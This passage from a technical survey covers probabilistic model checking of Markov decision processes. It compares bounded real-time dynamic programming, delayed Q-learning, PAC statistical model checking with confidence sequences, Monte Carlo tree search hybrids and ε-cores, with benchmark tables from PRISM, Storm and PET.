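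Haddad and Monmege show the need for such a rule with a Markov chain that starts in the middle of a line. The first step goes left or right with equal probability. Every later step moves either one place further out or back to the middle, each with probability 0.5. The target is ten places to one side of the middle, and a sink is ten places to the other. By symmetry, the probability of reaching the target is 0.5.

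With a threshold of 10⁻³ on the absolute change, PRISM returned 0.000977, the probability of going straight to the target in ten steps. With a threshold on the relative change, it returned 0.198. Interval iteration took 10,548 steps and returned the bounds 0.4995 and 0.5005.

The two bounds have a simple meaning once the end components are merged. After n steps, L is the highest probability of having reached the target within n moves, and U is the highest probability of not yet having fallen into the sink. In a Markov chain, the gap is therefore the probability that the system is still undecided. This leads to a limit on the number of steps. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which the system can always reach the target or the sink, whatever the policy. The chance of doing so within I steps is at least η^I, so interval iteration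 needs at most

I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

steps. For the chain, η is 0.5 and I is 10, which gives a limit of 70,710 steps. An algorithm that always ran for the maximum number of steps would take almost seven times as long as one that checks the gap.

Haddad and Monmege note that Brázdil and colleagues give no such analysis for their partial search. In the journal version of the rewrite, published in 2025, Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that the search's convergence rate is unknown and hard to analyse, because the search updates some states far more often than others and may never update some at all.

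Answering a question about the initial state alone can be much easier than answering it for every state. Haddad and Monmege give another Markov chain in which some states converge much more slowly than the initial one. With 20 states between the start and the two ends, the gap between the bounds meets a threshold of 2⁻¹⁹ after 19 steps in the initial state, but only after 257 in the slowest state. Interval iteration can stop sooner by checking the gap only in the initial state, but it still updates every state at each step. BRTDP goes further and avoids updating states that have little influence on the answer.

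For minimum probabilities, Haddad and Monmege merge end components differently. A policy can avoid the target by staying forever in any end component that does not contain it. The minimum probability there is 0, so the algorithm merges all such components into the sink. This would be wrong for maximum probabilities, since the system may have a good chance of reaching the target after leaving one of these components.

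In their rewrite, Brázdil and colleagues show that interval iteration is a special case of their general algorithm, where it starts with all the end components and updates every action in every state each time. The two methods thus have the same guarantee but differ in how much of the model they need to build.

### Experiments on four models

Brázdil and colleagues implemented BRTDP as an extension of PRISM and compared it with PRISM's fastest value iteration engine on 13 instances of four models. Three of the models were the network protocols Zeroconf, wlan (for wireless networks) and Firewire. The fourth, mer, came from earlier verification research, and the property checked on it had a time limit. BRTDP can handle such a limit by adding a step counter to each state, which multiplies the number of states.

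They tried three ways of picking the next state in a simulated run. The random rule follows the model's probabilities, as in the original RTDP. The largest-gap rule, from McMahan and colleagues, picks the possible next state where U and L are furthest apart. The round-robin rule takes the possible next states in turn, which removes chance from this step and makes termination certain. The precision was 10⁻⁸ for Zeroconf, where the probabilities are very small, and 10⁻⁶ for the others. The table shows seven of the instances, with times in seconds averaged over 20 runs.

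| Model | States | PRISM | Random | Largest gap | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, smallest | 3,001,911 | 129.9 | 7.40 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| Zeroconf, largest | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| wlan, smallest | 345,000 | 7.35 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| wlan, largest | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Firewire, largest | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
| mer, q = 0.9999 | 17,722,564 | 157.7 | 10.9 | 2.82 | 6.80 |
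| mer, q = 0.0001 | 17,722,564 | 158.5 | 67.0 | 2.42 | 4.44 |

With all three rules, BRTDP was faster than PRISM on every instance. The largest-gap rule was 88 times as fast as PRISM on the smallest Zeroconf instance and more than 190 times as fast on the largest wlan instance. On average, the search visited about a thousandth of the states.

The benefit is clearest in the wlan results. From the smallest to the largest instance, the number of states rose more than fourteenfold and PRISM's time rose elevenfold, but BRTDP always took about half a second. The additional states evidently had no influence on the answer. On Firewire, BRTDP took longer as the model grew, but with the largest-gap rule it was still about 19 to 31 times as fast as PRISM.

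Brázdil and colleagues report that the system can reach only hundreds of states under the optimal policy. At a precision of 10⁻⁶, the search can ignore a region only if its effect on the result is tiny. The saving therefore probably came more from actions that the search ruled out, like action b in the earlier example, than from regions that the system rarely enters.

One weakness of the comparison is that PRISM used the unsound stopping rule based on the change in one step. Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge this but say the results were precise enough on all these examples. The unsound rule does not exaggerate the speed-up, since computing an upper bound as well would have taken PRISM more time. However, PRISM computed a value for every state, while BRTDP answered the question only for the initial one.

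Four models are also too few to show how often a partial search helps. PRISM could build all of them, including an instance of mer with 26.6 million states, so the experiments measured time saved and did not test models too large for memory. The 2025 journal version has no new experiments. In it, Brázdil and colleagues write that the benefit depends heavily on the model's structure and that the search sometimes has to explore practically the whole model. Later researchers built models specifically to make BRTDP perform poorly.

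In 2014, when Brázdil and colleagues changed the mer model's parameter q from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the time for the random rule rose from 10.9 to 67.0 seconds. The number of states stayed the same, and PRISM's time hardly changed. The random rule took longer because the change made the transitions into some important states very unlikely, so random runs rarely reached them.

If the system enters such a state with probability 0.0001 and the state's bounds are still 0 and 1, that state alone adds 0.0001 to the gap, a hundred times the permitted 10⁻⁶. The search therefore has to visit it, but random runs do so only about once in 10,000 attempts. The largest-gap rule can go there as soon as the bounds of the more likely states are tighter. With the same change of q, the largest-gap rule's time fell slightly, from 2.82 to 2.42 seconds, and the round-robin rule also became faster. Failures of real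 systems are often rare events, so the choice of rule can matter a great deal in practice.

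## Guarantees when the system can only be sampled

BRTDP computes its bounds from the exact probabilities in the model, which someone testing a physical robot doesn't know. They can only choose the robot's actions and watch where it ends up. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that researchers usually simulate a Markov chain because the model is known but too large to analyse, whereas they simulate an MDP mainly because the probabilities are unknown. Each sample may then require a real experiment, so the number of samples matters more than the computing time.

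Sampling can support at most a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lies between bounds L and U that are less than ε apart. Unrepresentative samples can produce false bounds, and no later step would detect the error.

### What the program must know in advance

Samples alone are not enough, even for a PAC guarantee. Suppose a program tosses a coin until it lands heads, and every toss so far has landed tails. The probability of eventually getting heads is 0 if heads is impossible but 1 if each toss has a one-in-a-billion chance of heads, and no finite number of tails can rule out the second case.

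The program therefore needs some knowledge about the transitions. In the grey-box setting, it knows which next states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. In the black-box setting, it knows only a number p_min that is no larger than any non-zero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01 and an action can lead to a particular state, the probability of trying the action 459 times without reaching that state is below 0.01. After enough tries, the program can assume that it has seen every state the action can lead to.

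Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues note that p_min is easy to find from a model written in PRISM's language. For a machine with unknown error rates, an engineer may know every possible fault without knowing a lower limit on how often each one occurs.

Brázdil and colleagues chose the black-box setting in 2014. Their program receives the initial state, p_min, and upper limits on the number of states and the number of actions per state. It can look up which actions are available in a state and always observes the system's exact state, but every run starts in the initial state. If the program could instead sample any action in any state any number of times, a variant of BRTDP would be enough to give a PAC guarantee.

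### Delayed Q-learning

For this setting, Brázdil and colleagues adapted delayed Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Strehl and colleagues introduced in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2006). The adapted version places no time limit on reaching the target and provides both an upper and a lower bound, whereas the original provides only one.

The program explores as BRTDP does, always picking an action with the highest U. It cannot calculate the weighted average over the next states, so it estimates it from many visits. For each state-action pair it stores five numbers: U, L, running sums of the U-values and of the L-values of the next states it has seen, and a count of visits. Researchers call such a method model-free because it stores no transition probabilities.

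The program tries to update a pair's bounds only after m visits to that pair. It divides both sums by m and compares the averages with the current bounds, using a small margin ε̄ called the estimator precision. If the average of the U-values is more than 2ε̄ below U, the new U is that average plus ε̄. If the average of the L-values is more than 2ε̄ above L, the new L is that average minus ε̄. The program then restarts its count from zero.

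When the robot is at Ledge, crossing leads to Site with probability 0.7, to Start with 0.2 and to Ditch with 0.1. At first U is 1 for Site and Start and 0 for Ditch, so the average U-value after m visits is close to 0.9. With ε̄ = 0.001, the program sets U to about 0.901 and, by the same reasoning, L to about 0.699. BRTDP obtained exactly 0.9 and 0.7 from a single visit.

Adding ε̄ keeps U valid as long as the average is wrong by no more than ε̄. Requiring a difference of 2ε̄ means that every successful update moves a bound by at least ε̄. A bound between 0 and 1 can therefore change at most 1/ε̄ times, which limits how many updates the program can attempt and thus how many chances it has to make a mistake. Brázdil and colleagues divide the permitted error δ among these attempts and use Hoeffding's inequality to find the number of visits each one needs:

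m = ln(6|S||A|(1 + |S||A|/ε̄)/δ) / (2ε̄²),

where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 pairs, ε̄ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.5 and m is about 12.8 million. That is the cost of one attempt to update one pair, and the bounds of that pair may have to change hundreds of times.

The number of pairs has little effect on m because it appears only inside the logarithm. Increasing it from 1,000 to a million raises m to 19.7 million. The margin has a much larger effect. With ε̄ = 0.0001, m is 1.4 billion.

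The user cannot choose ε̄ freely, since small errors can add up on the way from a distant state to the initial one. In their 2024 rewrite, Brázdil and colleagues set

ε̄ = ε · p_min^|S| / (6|S|),

where p_min is now the smallest probability of any transition when the robot picks its actions uniformly at random. The power of |S| covers the worst case, a chain in which news about the last state has to pass through all the others and shrinks by a factor of p_min each time.

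For the robot with four states, p_min is 0.1, and a final precision of ε = 0.01 requires ε̄ to be about 4 × 10⁻⁸. With δ = 0.05, the rewrite's version of the formula, which has 16 in place of 6, gives m ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁵. The program would have to cross from Ledge that many times before it first tried to change the bounds there. For a model with 20 states, 40 actions and the same p_min, m exceeds 10⁴⁹.

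Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge in the rewrite that these numbers are impractical, and they suggest using tighter statistics and knowledge about the particular system to reduce them. They aimed to prove that both bounds can be obtained with so little information. Their 2014 experiments used only BRTDP. Kueffner and colleagues describe the number of samples that delayed Q-learning needs as astronomical even on toy examples.

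### Guessing end components from repetition

As in BRTDP, the program has to find and merge end components before the upper bound U can fall. But a program that can only sample has no complete record of transitions, so it has to infer from its runs that certain actions cannot take the system out of a set of states.

If a run goes on for a very long time without reaching the target or a known dead end, it is probably stuck in an end component. The program then collects all the state-action pairs that occurred at least i times in a run of 2i³ steps and merges them as an end component.

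The guess is wrong if the system could still have left by one of the collected actions and simply had not done so yet. It can also be wrong if the run visited some pairs often before it got stuck. Both errors become less likely as i grows, but the proof has to allow for an exit that requires a long series of unlikely steps. The rewrite therefore chooses i such that

|Act| · 2(1 + i²) · e^(−(i−1)·p_min^κ/κ) · p_min^(−κ) ≤ δ/4, with κ = |S| + 1,

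where |Act| is the total number of actions.

Suppose the robot can also wait at Start, which adds a third action there and lowers p_min to 1/15. With δ = 0.05, i must be about 220 million, and the run must last about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. At a billion steps per second, the program would take about 700 million years to establish that Start and the wait action form an end component, meaning that a robot that keeps waiting stays at Start. In the grey-box setting, the program is given the states each action can lead to, so it can find this end component immediately with a graph algorithm.

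### Errors in two proofs

While preparing the rewrite, Brázdil and colleagues found that a central lemma in their 2014 paper was false. The lemma implied that the algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy. It may never do so, because it follows the highest upper bounds, which can lead to the wrong choice, as in the earlier example with the values 0.5 and 0.504.

The proof applied a Chernoff bound to the number of times the program performed a certain kind of action over a series of time intervals. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound limits how far a sum of random variables is likely to stray from its expected value, but the form used in the proof requires the variables to be independent. They are not independent here, because what the program does in one interval can change U, which determines the actions it picks in the next.

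The 2006 paper contains a similar pair of errors. Strehl and colleagues also claimed that their algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy, and they applied Hoeffding's inequality to dependent variables at the same point in the argument. Brázdil and colleagues had reused that proof's structure, which probably explains why the mistake reappeared. The 2006 result had stood for 18 years when the rewrite appeared.

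The new proof does not use the claim about policies. In this proof, a pair has converged if its bound is within 3ε̄ of the average bound of its next states. With high probability, the program makes at most 2m|Act|/ε̄ visits to pairs whose upper bound has not converged, because it takes at most 2m such visits to the same pair to produce a successful update, and the number of successful updates is limited. The chance that a run meets such a pair therefore falls to zero. Once the upper bounds have stopped changing, the same argument applies to the lower bounds. A further lemma then shows that L and U differ by less than ε in the initial state. Brázdil and colleagues write that this argument can also repair the proof from 2006.

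For MDPs whose only end components are the target and the sink, the corrected theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops with a correct result with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of actions, 1/ε, the logarithm of δ and p_min^(−|S|). Because p_min^(−|S|) grows exponentially with the number of states, the theorem does not guarantee a feasible running time. The rewrite extends the method to MDPs with other end components by adding the probability of a wrong guess to the permitted error.

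### Estimating the transition probabilities

A program can learn much faster by storing how often each action led to each next state. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) takes this approach. Model-based methods like this one sample some runs, calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability, and compute bounds on the value from these intervals. They assume the least favourable probabilities within the intervals for the lower bound and the most favourable ones for the upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart, they sample more runs and repeat the calculations.

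The robot example shows how many samples this saves. Three of the robot's actions can each lead to more than one state, and together they have seven transition probabilities. Suppose the program knows which transitions are possible, samples each action 176,000 times and observes frequencies that exactly match the true probabilities. If it divides δ = 0.05 equally among the seven probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality gives each a margin of 0.004. In the least favourable case, crossing leads to Site with probability 0.696 and to Ditch with probability 0.104, so the value of Start is 0.696/0.8 = 0.870. In the most favourable case, it is 0.704/0.8 = 0.880. The gap is 0.01, the same precision for which delayed Q-learning needs 7.5 quadrillion samples per attempt.

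The method needs fewer samples than delayed Q-learning because it counts transitions. Delayed Q-learning averages the bounds of the next states, and these averages become outdated whenever the bounds improve, so it has to sample again. Transition counts never become outdated, so the program can recalculate all the bounds from the same counts as often as needed, but it has to store a number for every transition.

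Ashok and colleagues also proposed a faster variant. Brázdil and colleagues point out that its convergence remains unproved, as an appendix to the 2019 paper also states. Without a proof that its bounds will meet, users have no assurance that the variant will reach the requested precision.

In 2022, Agarwal, Guha and colleagues extended the model-based approach to long-run averages in discrete and continuous time, such as the average number of jobs a server completes per hour if it runs forever. Kueffner and colleagues say that the 2022 proof and those in five other papers contain an error about when a program may stop.

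### Stopping while data still arrive

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the experimenter fixes the number of samples beforehand. The programs in these papers instead calculate intervals after each round and stop when the result is precise enough. They allow the full error probability δ in every round, so the total probability of error can exceed δ. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right.

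With unlimited rounds, the error probability can rise to 1. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations of an n-sample average from the true probability shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n, while the width of an ordinary interval shrinks at exactly that rate. If δ stays fixed, the true probability will therefore fall outside the interval again and again.

This need not matter if the program happens to stop when its interval contains the true value, but Kueffner and colleagues construct a case in which it can stop only when the interval is wrong. A system moves to a middle state with probability p and from there to the target with certainty, so the value is p. The program samples the first step many times but has hardly any data on the second, whose interval is still 0 to 1. The interval for the value therefore runs from 0 to the upper limit for the first step. If the requested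 precision is exactly p, the program can stop only when that upper limit drops below p, and the interval then excludes the true value.

The example is contrived, and Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably. They attribute this to the inequality producing much wider intervals than necessary. A published analysis of Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are narrower, had already shown that stopping in this way can break the guarantee. The flaw therefore invalidates the proofs but does not show that the published results were wrong.

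One remedy is to divide δ among the rounds. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues allowed an error of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to δ. Kueffner and colleagues say this is the only sound method they know of that predates their own, although its original code did not divide the error properly.

The number of samples a program needs depends strongly on how it divides δ, the permitted probability of error, among its checks. Suppose it must estimate a single probability to within 0.01 with δ = 0.05, using Hoeffding's inequality. A single check planned in advance takes 18,445 samples. If the program checks after 200, 400, 800 samples and so on, and makes the share of δ for check i proportional to 1/i², it stops after 51,200. If it applies the same rule after every sample, it needs about 139,000. If it instead halves the share after every sample, it never reaches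 the target, because the margin of error never falls below 0.58.

Confidence sequences avoid much of this loss. They are series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however long the series continues. The ones that performed best in the study by Kueffner and colleagues work like a series of bets. To test the hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time, the program predicts the chance of heads from the earlier tosses. If it predicts 0.6, it multiplies a running score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails.

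If the hypothesis is true, the expected score stays at 1 whatever the program predicts. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. If δ is 0.05, the program can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the score exceeds 20. If the true chance of heads is 0.6 and the predictions are accurate, rejection takes about 150 tosses. At any moment, the interval consists of all the probabilities that the test has not rejected.

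Kueffner and colleagues also apply this test to all of an action's next states together. Their "value test" finds the lowest and highest average value among the distributions that the data have not ruled out, so it does not have to divide the permitted error among individual transitions. In experiments on single distributions, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals that used the entire permitted error on one planned check.

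### How many samples this saves

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark models with 62 to about 345,000 states. They repeated every experiment ten times, with a limit of two minutes per run. Each score in the table is the average ratio of the samples a method needed to the samples the best method needed on the same model.

| Method | When it computes bounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
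| Value test | while sampling | 1.3 |
| Hoeffding, error proportional to 1/i² | while sampling | 3.3 |
| Hoeffding, error proportional to 1/i² | after each round | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding, error halved each time | after each round | 22 |
| Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | after each round | 50 |

Kueffner and colleagues summarise this as 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That factor compares the older method with whichever method did best on each model, and a user cannot know in advance which one that will be. The value test alone needed about 38 times fewer samples than the older method.

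Much of the improvement did not require new statistics. The last four methods in the table all use Hoeffding's inequality, yet their scores range from 3.3 to 50. The bottom two divide the error the same way. They differ mainly in how they choose actions and in the length of their rounds, which start at a few hundred runs in one method and at 100,000 or more in the other. On an easy model, the method with longer rounds has to keep sampling long after it has enough data. Computing bounds while sampling also helps because the program can use the latest upper bounds to choose its next actions, as BRTDP does.

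The precision in these experiments was low. The permitted gap between the bounds was 0.05 on seven models, but 0.7 and 0.9 on two models of the wireless network protocol. With a gap of 0.9, the bounds could be 0.05 and 0.95, which would be almost useless to an engineer. BRTDP reached a gap of 10⁻⁶ on models with millions of states. The number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so reducing the gap from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ would require about 2.5 billion times as many samples.

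Rare failures are harder still because, unlike BRTDP, a program that only samples cannot steer its runs into unlikely states. Even to show with 95% confidence that a single action causes a crash with probability below one in a million, the program needs about three million trials without a crash.

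## Where guided exploration saves work and where it does not, 2018 to 2026

BRTDP works with exact probabilities, but it uses simulated runs to choose which states to update, and a run can take a very long time to end. Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues built a small model in which this happens in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*. A communication protocol tries to send a message from each of three states. A success returns it to the first state. A failure, which is very unlikely, moves it to the next state, and three failures in a row take it to the target. The protocol has no choices and no dead ends, so it eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

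Suppose each attempt fails with probability p = 0.01. The average number of steps until three failures in a row is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ = 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100.

BRTDP has to simulate all these steps before it updates any bound. Ending the run at the first success would not help, because only one attempt in a million would then reach the target. Value iteration instead updates all three states from the known probabilities at each step, so the lower bound in the first state is above zero after the third step. A simple check of the model's graph would even show that the protocol is certain to reach the target, since it can end nowhere else.

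### Starting the simulation deeper in the model

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go and chess, can start its simulations close to the target. It builds a tree of states that the system can reach, with the initial state at the root. In each round, the algorithm walks from the root to a leaf, adds all the leaf's possible next states to the tree, and picks one of them. It then simulates a run from that state and records the outcome in every node on the path back to the root.

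To choose its way down the tree, the algorithm gives each node the score

v/n + C · √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to the node, v is the number of those visits whose run reached the target, and N is the number of visits to the node above. The first term favours nodes that have led to the target often, and the second favours nodes with few visits. The constant C sets the balance between the two.

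This score does not include the transition probabilities. An ordinary simulation of the protocol moves from the first state to the second only once in 100 attempts. Suppose the tree search has followed the return to the first state ten times and the step to the second state once, without reaching the target. With C = 25, the return has a score of 12.2 and the step has a score of 38.7, so the search goes to the second state next. Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues find that the target joins the tree after three rounds.

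MCTS alone gives an estimate with no bound on its error, so the hybrid algorithm, MCTS-BRTDP, also stores L and U for every state. It uses the score inside the tree and BRTDP's rules in the simulated run below it, then updates both bounds along the whole path using the known probabilities. The bounds stay valid, as in BRTDP, because the tree changes only the order of the updates. Like BRTDP, the hybrid also merges end components.

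Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues tested these algorithms on twelve models. Six were standard benchmarks, and the other six each combined a benchmark with the hard protocol. In the three "branch" models, the first action leads to either the benchmark or the protocol. In the three "comp" models, both run side by side. The table gives the median time in seconds over 15 runs. A dash means that the program ran out of memory or exceeded the ten-minute limit. The last column gives the number of states that the hybrid visited.

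| Model | States | Hybrid | BRTDP | Value iteration | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 22,656 | 6.48 | 6.15 | 1.13 | 7,263 |
| leader | 237,656 | 15.79 | 15.06 | 8.94 | 137,663 |
| firewire | 212,268 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 6.99 | 679 |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 0.07 | 0.08 | – | 530 |
| mer | 17,722,564 | 4.79 | 3.63 | – | 4,710 |
| comp-firewire | 849,072 | 9.55 | – | 20.77 | 1,658 |
| comp-wlan | 23,832,932 | 2.25 | – | – | 1,794 |
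| comp-zeroconf | 12,007,644 | 29.55 | – | – | 3,282 |

On the standard models, the hybrid was about as fast as BRTDP. On the comp models, the only guided methods to finish within the time limit were the hybrid and a variant with purely random simulated runs, and the variant failed on comp-zeroconf. Value iteration finished only comp-firewire, in about twice the hybrid's time. BRTDP failed on all three comp models, even though a few thousand states were enough to answer the question. Guided exploration can therefore fail even when the relevant part of the model is small, if the simulated runs take too long to end.

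BRTDP had the opposite problem on the consensus and leader models. Its runs ended, but it had to visit about a third of the states in consensus and over 130,000 of the 237,656 in leader. Value iteration was faster on both because it needs less computation to update a state when it can go through the whole model in order.

The missing times for value iteration exaggerate the advantage of the guided methods. In 2014, PRISM, also using value iteration, had solved models the same size as mer and wlan in under three minutes. The failures in 2018 were probably due to PRISM's default memory settings. The hard cases were also artificial, so the test shows that the hybrid overcomes this weakness but not how often the weakness occurs in practice.

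### Cores: one exploration for many questions

BRTDP explores a model for one target. Its bounds can't be reused for a second target, so the search has to start again. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, make the exploration independent of the target. They define an ε-core as a set of states that the system has a probability below ε of ever leaving, whatever the policy. The set of all reachable states is always a core, since the system never leaves it, but there may be a much smaller one.

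A core is enough to answer any question about reachability to within ε. To get a lower bound, the program assumes that the system never reaches the target after leaving the core. To get an upper bound, it assumes that the system always does. The two bounds differ by less than ε because the system leaves the core with probability below ε. If a set of states is not a core, looking only at that set gives an answer that is off by at least ε for at least one question. It puts the maximum probability of reaching a state outside the set at 0, but the true maximum is at least ε.

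Finding the smallest core is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm is likely to exist. Křetínský and Meggendorfer instead adapt BRTDP to find a reasonably small one. Their program stores a single number U for each state, which is now an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unexplored state. U starts at 1 and drops to 0 in a state that the system can never leave, and the updates carry this value back towards the initial state. In each run, the program picks the action with the highest U, then draws the next state in proportion to its transition probability times its U. This steers the run towards states that are both likely to be reached and poorly explored. Once U in the initial state is below ε, the explored states form a core.

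The program can then use the same core for any number of targets, for minimum and maximum probabilities, and for requirements over time, such as every request eventually getting an answer. It can also compute long-run average rewards if it has the lowest and highest reward any state can give. If the user later wants more precision, the search continues from the stored bounds.

The table shows some results for ε = 10⁻⁶, with limits of 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. Brp is a file transfer protocol, cyclin is a model of the cell cycle, and airplane is an invented example in which cosmic radiation can flip a bit in the flight computer.

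| Model | States | Time to build | Core | Time to find core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf, 5 probes | 496,291 | 13 s | 820 | 1 s |
| zeroconf, 15 probes | 4.7 million | 120 s | 766 | 1 s |
| brp, up to 1,000 retries | 261,323 | 8 s | 1,437 | 1 s |
| airplane, one way, large | out of memory | – | 6 | under 1 s |
| wlan | 345,000 | 8.2 s | 345,000 | 74 s |
| airplane, return, small | 20,413 | 1 s | timed out | – |
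| cyclin, 5 molecules | 2.3 million | 118 s | timed out | – |

Most states of zeroconf occur only after several address collisions and lost messages. Raising the number of probes adds more of these unlikely states and leaves the core about the same size. In brp, allowing 1,000 retries instead of ten makes the model 89 times as large, but the core stays the same because long series of failed transmissions are rare.

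The core of wlan was the whole model, and finding it took nine times as long as building the model directly. Yet in 2014, BRTDP had answered a question about a wlan model with the same number of states in only about half a second. It could do this because it can ignore everything beyond the target and drop an action as soon as a better one is known. A core has to allow for every target and every policy, so it must contain any state that some policy reaches with a probability of at least ε.

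Křetínský and Meggendorfer originally claimed that, apart from a few special cases, every question requires a core. They and their reviewers later found a counterexample with two actions. One reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a dead end. The other leads to a dead end with probability 0.3 and to an unexplored region with probability 0.7, so it can reach the target with probability at most 0.7. The answer is therefore 0.8 whatever the region contains, but for any ε below 0.7, a core has to include part of the region. Křetínský and Meggendorfer report that they rarely saw such a structure in their experiments. The results for wlan suggest that savings tied to one particular question matter more than this remark implies.

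### PET and the tool comparisons

Partial exploration has a maintained tool, whereas research prototypes often disappear after a paper. *PET* (Meggendorfer, 2022) presents the Partial Exploration Tool, a Java program for reachability, long-run averages and cores. The tool has taken part in QComp, a series of friendly competitions between tools for probabilistic models.

In *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues compared nine tools, including PRISM-TUMheuristics, apparently a forerunner of PET. The rules that year put such tools at a disadvantage because competitors could use value iteration with the unsound stopping rule. Slower tools with guaranteed error bounds "were essentially penalised for producing correct results", as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues later wrote in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative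 Verification*. The 2020 competition therefore had separate tracks for different guarantees. The four tools in the track that required every result to be within a relative error of 10⁻⁶ were PET, Storm, PRISM and mcsta.

The 2023 competition compared the speed of PET, Storm and MultiGain 2.0 (a tool based on linear programming) on 20 MDP benchmarks. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that Storm was the fastest on 19 of them. The tools computed the best long-run average reward, such as the average number of requests served per step, so the test did not measure how well PET computes the probability of reaching a target. The table shows times in seconds for six of the benchmarks.

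| Model | States | Storm | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 1,088 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
| mer (3) | 15,622 | 0.81 | 16.17 |
| consensus | 104,576 | 4.83 | 4,505 |
| mer (4) | 119,305 | 41.82 | 41.52 |
| eajs | 193,728 | 0.71 | 345 |
| wlan | 284,446 | 1.26 | 24.8 |

PET never took less than 1.7 seconds, even on a model with 184 states, probably because a Java program needs that long to start. Startup time cannot explain the gap on the consensus model, where PET took 75 minutes and Storm took five seconds. When a guided search explores most of a model, it has to simulate runs, repeatedly look for end components, and update the same states many times, which takes longer than going through a finished list of states.

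PET was faster only on mer (4), and by only 0.3 seconds. From mer (3) to mer (4), the number of states rose almost eightfold, Storm's time rose 52-fold, and PET's rose 2.6-fold. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that PET's time rose so little because it had to explore only a very small part of the model. If this continued, PET would be far ahead on the next larger version, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

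The largest model in the test had fewer than 300,000 states, and Storm could easily build all of them. The result therefore supports Storm as the first choice for long-run averages on models of this size. It gives no information about models too large to fit into memory, which are the reason researchers developed partial exploration.

*Playing Games with your PET* (2024) describes the second version of the tool, which also handles stochastic games, where two opposing players choose the actions. It was the first tool with a sound and efficient method for such games when the aim is to reach a target, avoid one, or achieve a good long-run average. Here too, partial exploration was far faster than complete exploration on some models and far slower on others.

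Partial exploration does not suit one common type of question, such as finding the highest expected total cost until a task is finished. Even if the system enters a region with probability only 10⁻⁹, a cost of 10¹² inside it would add 1,000 to the expected total. Probabilities never exceed 1, and a long-run average never exceeds the highest reward of a single step, but a total has no such limit, so the program cannot compute an upper bound without some advance knowledge of the unexplored region.

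### Which models suit a partial search

The favourable examples of small cores were hand-picked. Křetínský and Meggendorfer also tried their program on 215 instances from the whole PRISM benchmark suite, and the results were much weaker. Where the search succeeded, the core contained 75% of the states on average. Of the 20 families of models in the suite, only six had cores smaller than the model on average, and in one of these the saving was 3%.

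Many of these models have no unlikely states to leave out. In CSMA, the only randomness is the choice of a waiting time after a collision, and the smallest probability is about 1/10. Even six outcomes this unlikely in a row have a probability of about one in a million, so a core with ε = 10⁻⁶ cannot leave out the states they lead to. Most of the states come from the different orders in which parallel components can act. Since a policy chooses that order, none of these states is unlikely under every policy.

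Křetínský and Meggendorfer expect better results for models that include hardware faults, sensor noise and transmission errors. The results for zeroconf and brp support this, as both models contain unlikely failures. But guided exploration suits a model with many rare faults only if those faults have little effect on the answer, and engineers often add faults to a model because they do affect it.

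Large end components are a second obstacle. If the system can reach one state of an end component with a probability of at least ε, it can reach all the others with that probability too, so the core has to contain the whole component. A protocol that restarts forever may consist of one large end component, in which case the search spends time on simulations and still has to explore the entire model. This explains many of the failures in the benchmark suite. Even on the 117 instances without this problem, finding a core took 14 seconds on average when it succeeded, while building the whole model took 4 seconds.

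A limit on the number of steps can help with such systems. An n-step core is a set of states that the system leaves within n steps with probability below ε. Křetínský and Meggendorfer computed these cores for several values of n, and their results also show how the length of the runs affects the search. Columns two to four of the table give, for the whole benchmark suite, the average share of the model's states in the core, the share of instances on which the search failed, and the share on which it succeeded although the program could not build the whole model.

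| Steps | States in core | Search failed | Only the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 3% | 21% |
| 100 | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| 500 | 66% | 38% | 3% |
| no limit | 75% | 42% | 7% |

The search nearly always worked with a limit of ten steps, even on models too large to build. But most of this advantage was gone at 100 steps, and ten steps are too few for most questions about a real protocol.

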